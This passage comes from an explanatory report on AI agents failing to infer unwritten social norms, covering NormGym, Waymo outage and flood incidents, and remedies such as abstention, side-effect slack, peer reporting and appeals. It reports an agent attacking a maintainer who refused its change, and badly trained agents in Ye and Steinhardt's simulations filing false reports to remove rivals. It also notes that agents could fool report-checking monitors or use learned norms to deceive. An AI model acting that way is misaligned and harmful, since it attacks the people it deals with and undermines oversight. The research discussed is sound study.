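Matching a group's style works badly when some members have habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members such habits and measured how often the newcomer copied them. In one run, the real norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified it, but its description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In general, the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more irrelevant habits it copied. The modules that used sanctions copied these habits somewhat less, but still didn't reliably separate them from the norm.

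Simple evidence can separate them. If one member uses a lightning bolt and a star, the other uses only a lightning bolt, and they keep answering each other, then the star can't be required. A newcomer could also leave the star out once and see whether the replies stop.

Copying the star anyway is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so the researchers gave copying a downside. They capped messages at 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the cap. The sensible response was to drop the sonnet and keep following the norm, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With the strongest model, each fell by more than half. Preschool children do better, according to research that Wynn and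 colleagues cite, because they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

These were mostly small models. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, the members were GPT-5 Nano, and the modules ran on Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Nano or Gemma 4 31B. All are far weaker than the best models available when the paper appeared in October 2026. The paper presents only one model in the memory test, Claude Sonnet, as frontier-level, and doesn't give its version number. The experiment therefore shows how small models fail, but not whether the best ones fail in the same way.

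### A community with public penalties

*NormGym*, from November 2026, tests stronger models and makes the sanctions easier to see. The newcomer moves around a simplified café, drawn as a grid, with six to ten agents in total. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. A hidden norm might require everyone to leave by the left door, to move only on even-numbered turns or to queue in a zigzag. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on the offender for one turn.

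After 200 turns, the newcomer's stated belief about the norm is fixed, and the test begins. The researchers arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Goals reached | Both goals, no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
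| Four small open models | 3.0–49.7% | 0–3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow nearly all the norms when it was told them, so most of its failures without that help came from not working out what the norms were. What Claude Opus 5 did learn carried over well to buildings it hadn't seen, such as a bank or a library, where it scored 51.3%.

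The human figure is less impressive than it looks because the table counts only the best person on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had an independent 41% chance of success on a single test, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The human test was meant only to confirm that people could solve the tasks.

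The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after another agent got a red cross, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty. A single case should have been enough to reject the rule, but the model changed its belief only after receiving a penalty itself. The human participants mostly reported learning from others, or equally from others and their own mistakes.

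In the toner test, by contrast, some models changed their behaviour dramatically in response to news of another company's fine, but they already knew which rule the fine was for. In the café, a model has to work out which feature of a move led to the red cross, and that seems to be the hard part.

Part of the effect may come from how the test presents the evidence. The newcomer reads about its own penalties in the prompt and in its memory, but sees other agents' penalties as marks in a picture. That can't explain the 173 moves, though, because the newcomer's memory included other agents' positions.

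### Will stronger models solve it?

Agents do badly at learning a community's norms, and there are two views of why. One is that learning a norm is ordinary inference from limited evidence, and models will get better at it as they have at mathematics and programming. The other, held by Wynn and colleagues, is that it is a separate ability that models won't gain through general progress. They write that the gap is "not merely a byproduct of insufficient prompting or scale" and call for new designs that can identify which behaviour caused a sanction.

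Their own results give the first view considerable support. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 68.5% of the time, about twice as often as either smaller model. The Infer + Edit module's rate rose from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma. In *NormGym*, the best large model succeeded more than half the time, while the small models almost never did.

Stronger models may also be less prone to copying. *NormGym* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. This is encouraging, but the test left out norms the model had found harder. Claude Opus 5 also had a milder version of the problem. Of the separate rules in its final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm, such as areas to keep out of.

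There is also evidence for the second view. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached more of its goals than GPT-5.6 Sol but had only about half as many successes without a violation, so a model that is better at the task isn't necessarily better at learning the norm. The stronger models' beliefs also improved quickly over the first 50 turns, then levelled off well short of the truth even though the models were still being penalized. In the toner test, benchmark scores didn't predict which models complied. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the second-highest compliance, ahead of models more than twenty times its size. However, that test measures willingness to follow a stated rule rather than the ability to discover one.

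If norm learning is a separate ability, training aimed at it should help, but so far it has helped only a little. *NormGym* trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general kinds. The best training combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions, and it raised success from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 tests (three per norm). Some of the gain probably came from getting better at the task itself, since the share of goals reached also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1%. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more.

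For now, the evidence favours the first view on learning a single, consistently enforced norm, which bigger models are clearly better at. It is much less clear that they are learning from what happens to others. That ability matters more outside the laboratory, where an agent that has to offend a group to learn its rules may not get a second chance.

### Results that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same tests, with new norms, to each new generation of general-purpose models. Each model should also take the test with the norm supplied, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, scoring 90.7% when given the norm and 44.0% when it was hidden. If later models closed that gap without special training, and learned as readily from others' penalties as from their own, the case for treating norm learning as a separate ability would no longer hold. If they followed stated norms almost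 perfectly but stayed near 50% on hidden ones for several generations, it would be hard to keep expecting general progress to fix the problem.

A second experiment could remove the social part by keeping the same grid, hidden rules and red crosses, but describing the other agents as parts of a machine and the crosses as fault lights. A model that did equally badly would have a general weakness in finding rules, while one that did much better would have a specific problem with norms.

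Researchers could also train one copy of a strong model to infer norms and another, for just as long, on puzzles about hidden rules with no social content. They could then test both on a kind of norm that neither had encountered. If the first copy did better, that would be good evidence that norm learning needs its own training.

None of these experiments would show what an agent does with a norm after learning it. Wynn and colleagues warn that a model skilled at picking up a group's conventions could use them to deceive its members. The matplotlib agent received the rule and the reason for it in plain words, and responded with an attack. To test how agents use the norms they learn, researchers would need to state a norm that blocks the agent's goal, give the agent the means to retaliate, and count how often it accepts the refusal.

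## What reduces these failures, and what does it cost?

Even the best models often fail to infer what a group expects of them, so developers and operators need other ways to limit the damage. The simplest is to keep a system out of conditions it can't handle.

### Staying within stated conditions

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the conditions the car is meant for (its operational design domain), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

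Restricting where and when a system operates can protect people before engineers have repaired its software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). According to the recall report from NHTSA (2026), Waymo first responded that same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from more of the fast roads that might flood. Such restrictions reduce service, often unnecessarily, because most roads that might flood on a wet day don't.

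This remedy works only if a person or the car itself can tell when the car has left its domain. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold outside the domain and that the boundary is hard to recognise in a complex environment. Waymo gets warning of heavy rain from weather forecasts, but it has no comparable warning of a fire.

A car can also fail to handle a situation inside its domain, because the domain describes what the makers intended, which can be more than the model learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that reads traffic signs for the European market. Its domain includes rare European signs but not Chinese ones. The software may still never have learned a rare European sign, because the training data contained so few pictures of it.

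A list of conditions also does not help when a norm changes within the same setting. The program that delivered evening messages was still running in the office it was built for.

### When to ask a person

A system can also hand doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them, which engineers call abstention. Its designers have to choose how doubtful a case must be before the system hands it over.

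Suppose a mistake costs $100, asking a person costs $4 in delay and staff time, and that person is wrong 1% of the time. Asking then costs $5 on average, the $4 plus 1% of $100. Deciding alone costs, on average, $100 times the system's chance of being wrong, so the system should ask when that chance is above 5%.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 decisions each have a 0.1% chance of a mistake, 150 have a 2% chance, 40 have a 10% chance and 10 have a 50% chance.

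| When the system asks | Questions | Expected mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 12.8 | 1,280 |
| p above 20% | 10 | 7.9 | 830 |
| p above 5% | 50 | 4.3 | 630 |
| p above 1% | 200 | 2.8 | 1,080 |
| Always | 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

Asking a person about every case leads to more mistakes than asking about only 50, because the person is less reliable than the system on the 800 easy cases.

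The best threshold depends on circumstances too. If a disturbance moves 300 of the easy cases into the 10% group, the number of questions rises from 50 to 350. If the resulting queue raises the cost of a question from 4 to 12, the threshold should rise to 13%. The system should then stop asking about the 10% group, which is now much larger.

All of this assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate. After a concept shift, the system may assign high confidence to a wrong decision and so not ask. The vacuum cleaner in Little Rock, for example, registered no uncertainty.

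### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

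In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them due to ordinary congestion. The figure of about 1,500 stalled cars from Senator Cortese's office therefore seems to be a number of stops. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. But the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline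 for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A queue like this can build up quickly. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each answer took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 questions a minute. They would keep up with 100 questions a minute, but at 200 the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

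Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in the cars' queries about dark traffic signals, which is in effect a shift detector. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer queries. That should shorten the queue, but it gives people fewer chances to notice something a car has missed. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that workers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they deal with each car separately.

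### Do people catch the mistakes?

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless car companies about their remote workers. All seven refused to disclose how often those workers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how close the companies are to an overload like the one in San Francisco.

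The inquiry also criticises delays in the connection between car and worker. Average one-way delays ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and Waymo's was 0.15 seconds for workers in the United States and 0.25 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph a car travels 11 feet in a quarter of a second. Most of the companies' workers only give advice, though, so the delay matters much less than it would if they were steering. Tesla's workers are an exception, as they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, a long queue for a worker is a bigger danger than a slow connection.

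Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. Markey doubts this because a car in Austin followed a remote worker's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. His doubt is justified, since a car that requests help because it can't interpret a situation can't easily tell when the answer is wrong. Overseas staffing can't explain the mistake, because the worker was in Michigan, though Markey also asks whether the worker had an American driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its overseas staff. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) asks the regulator to investigate remote help but doesn't want to abolish it, writing that it may be an important backup.

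The promise that a person makes the final decision is also common outside driving. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes software that Toronto used to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. Officials replied that a person always made the final decision, but they didn't say how often that person had overruled the software. The essay also cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight gives a false sense of security and lends legitimacy to faulty tools.

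Even a conscientious reviewer may achieve little when mistakes are rare. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and catches 30 of the mistakes, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 19. The number of mistakes falls from 50 to 39. If the reviewer overturned 4% of the correct decisions, the number of mistakes would rise to 58. An operator can find out whether its own reviewers reduce mistakes or add to them by slipping cases with known answers into their work.

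Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. For the father in San Francisco, a call to the doctor's office could have supplied it.

### Two extra minutes to avoid a splash

For milder harm, a system can learn from complaints and accept slightly worse performance on its main task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method in which the system collects feedback about its side effects, learns to predict which actions will cause them, and then makes a new plan. The new plan must minimize side effects without reducing performance on the main task by more than a fixed allowance, called slack.

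Suppose a car has three possible routes and an allowance of 10%. The fastest route takes 20 minutes, so the car may take up to 22.

| Route | Time | Pedestrians splashed | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 5 | Yes |
| B | 22 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| C | 25 minutes | 0 | No |

The car takes route B. The method finds the smallest allowance that would avoid all splashes by removing every action that causes one and planning again. The best remaining route takes 25 minutes, so the car would need an allowance of five minutes, or 25%. If every route caused a splash, no allowance would be enough.

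A more familiar approach is to count each splash as a set number of minutes, add these to the travel time, and minimise the total. The car would choose A if a splash counted as less than half a minute, B if it counted as between half a minute and three minutes, and C if it counted as more. An allowance is easier to set, because a passenger can probably say how late they are willing to be, while few people could say how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid splashing a stranger. However, a car with an allowance will use all of it for even a tiny improvement. It would take 22 minutes instead of 20 to reduce the splashes from five to four.

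Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on small simulated maps, where a car could avoid splashes by driving slowly through puddles. After 500 answers about randomly chosen actions, the car caused much less harm. Corrections, in which a person stops the car and specifies a better action, required fewer examples but constant supervision. Demonstrations of good driving were less reliable, because the car learned nothing about situations they left out. The feedback was also simulated, so the tests don't show how well the method works with real people's patchy and contradictory complaints.

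The method also depends on what the car's model represents. The car did worse when the researchers let it learn only from its speed, without information about puddles or pedestrians. It could learn that somebody disapproved, but couldn't connect the disapproval with a puddle. In such cases, the researchers suggest changing the surroundings instead, for example by removing a rug that a robot keeps dirtying. A homeowner can do that, but a taxi company can't remove the puddles from a city's streets.

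Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude safety-critical harm because the method puts the task first. If the second-to-last column counted injured pedestrians, the car would still take route B and injure one person, because avoiding all injuries would take three minutes too long. If the car treated stopping for a school bus the same way, it might wait two minutes and then drive past the children. The researchers say developers should respond to dangerous side effects by redesigning the model and testing it extensively before using it again, which may mean suspending the service.

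### Agents that report one another

Software agents could also enforce norms on one another, as people do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) tested this in three simulations, in which agents competed to market products on social media, win users for chatbots, or catch fish in a shared lake. Their instructions stated the norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and let them report violators. A reported agent could lose its place and all further rewards.

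Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win by any means, and some of these also had hints or orders to misuse the reports.

With the simplest system, one report was enough to remove an agent. The badly trained agents used false reports to remove competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents almost as fast as badly trained ones. The same badly trained agents mostly told the truth in the fishing simulation, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

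Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems. In the second, a small language model checks each report. The third also removes anyone whose report fails the check. The last two give each agent a reputation, which falls after false reports and determines how much its next report counts. In the most elaborate system, each false report costs more than the one before:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

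Here v is the number of valid reports, f is the number of false ones, and k sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. With k = 3, one false report reduces this to 1/3, so two such agents must then report to trigger a check. The agent needs six valid reports to get back to 2/3. After a second false report, it needs 18 valid reports in total.

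The table gives some of the results. A score of 1 means a system does no better than random removal, and higher scores mean it removes more bad agents for each good one it removes.

| System | Marketing, badly trained agents | Chatbots, badly trained agents | Fishing, badly trained agents | Chatbots, agents ordered to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
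| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Removing false reporters works extremely well against agents that lie constantly, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistake. Reputation with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

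These results are encouraging for norms that are already written down, but they provide little evidence about unwritten ones, because every agent received the rules in its instructions. The labels came from another language model, which agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of the agents. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents aren't simply good or bad, and that a clever one could try to fool the model that checks reports. Outside a simulation, the owner of a banned agent might also open a new account with a fresh reputation, unless the penalty is tied to the owner.

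### Giving up on a task

An agent can also stop when a rule prevents it from finishing a task. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under such a code, the agent that attacked Shambaugh should have accepted his refusal and left the bug alone.

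There is no evidence yet about how well the code works, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it appeared. Microsoft plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. Vague wording and deadlines may make the code less effective, as they reduced compliance in the toner experiment. A model also has to recognise that a rule applies before it can give up on a task because of the rule.

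Giving up also has drawbacks, most obviously when the rule is out of date or its author forgot an exception. It can harm other people too. An order goes unplaced when an office assistant stops work, but a car that stops at an intersection may block an ambulance.

### Putting a wrong decision right

Some failures will get past every safeguard, and the people they harm need a way to get the decisions reversed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to *The bait and switch*, an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud from 2013, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to discover. Officials had previously reviewed each case, but under the new system nobody could overrule the algorithm, which stayed in use for more than six years.

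An appeal process must tell the person affected about the decision and the facts behind it, and the reviewer must be able to consider new evidence and change the result. Deanna Amato's Robodebt bill and Google's response to the father in San Francisco showed that an appeal form alone is not enough.

Speed matters because harm can build up during the wait, and a correction can come too late to help, as it did for the breast cancer post. A benefits office can avoid much of the harm by not collecting a disputed debt until the appeal is over. At 4% interest, waiting three months for A$5,200 costs the office A$52 if the debt is real, and spares the claimant from having to find the money if it is false. Some people would no doubt appeal just to gain time, so the office would also need enough staff to decide cases quickly.

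Individual appeals are a poor remedy for a fault that affects many people in the same way. If a formula makes 10,000 wrong decisions, 5% of the people affected appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed, the process corrects 450 decisions and leaves 9,550. An operator should treat a cluster of successful appeals as a sign of a common cause and look for everyone else it affected. England's reversal on A-level grades also helped students who would never have appealed.

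An appeal cannot undo the harm from a delayed ambulance or a collision. In these cases, quick reversal means switching off the faulty function before it fails again, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving.

### Which remedy fits which trigger?

The remedies differ in how well they handle changes over time, changes of place, and rules that were missing from the start.

| Remedy | Change over time | Change of place | Missing rule |
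|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Helps if someone can detect the new condition | Helps most, because a map can exclude unfamiliar places | Doesn't help inside the domain |
| Asking a person | Helps if the system becomes less confident, but a sudden change can overload staff | Helps if the new place looks unfamiliar to the system | Rarely helps, because the system sees no reason to ask |
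| Side-effect allowance | Helps with mild harm if feedback continues | Helps once local people have given feedback | Helps with mild harm if the model represents the relevant features |
| Reports and bans among agents | Helps if someone updates the norms | Helps if someone supplies the local norms | Doesn't help until someone states the rule |
| Giving up on a task | Helps if the current rule is stated | Helps if the local rule is stated | Doesn't help |
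| Appeal and reversal | Helps after the harm, if it is reversible | The same | The same, and can reveal the rule |

Updating a model works for changes over time if the new labels reflect current norms. A cap on emergency fares adds one missing rule, but somebody still has to notice the emergency.

A missing rule is the hardest trigger to prepare for, because most of these remedies need someone to have stated the rule or the system to register some uncertainty. The first sign is usually a person's objection. A company that makes complaining easy and has staff who can turn complaints into new rules or tests will therefore find missing rules sooner than one that waits for its accuracy figures to fall.
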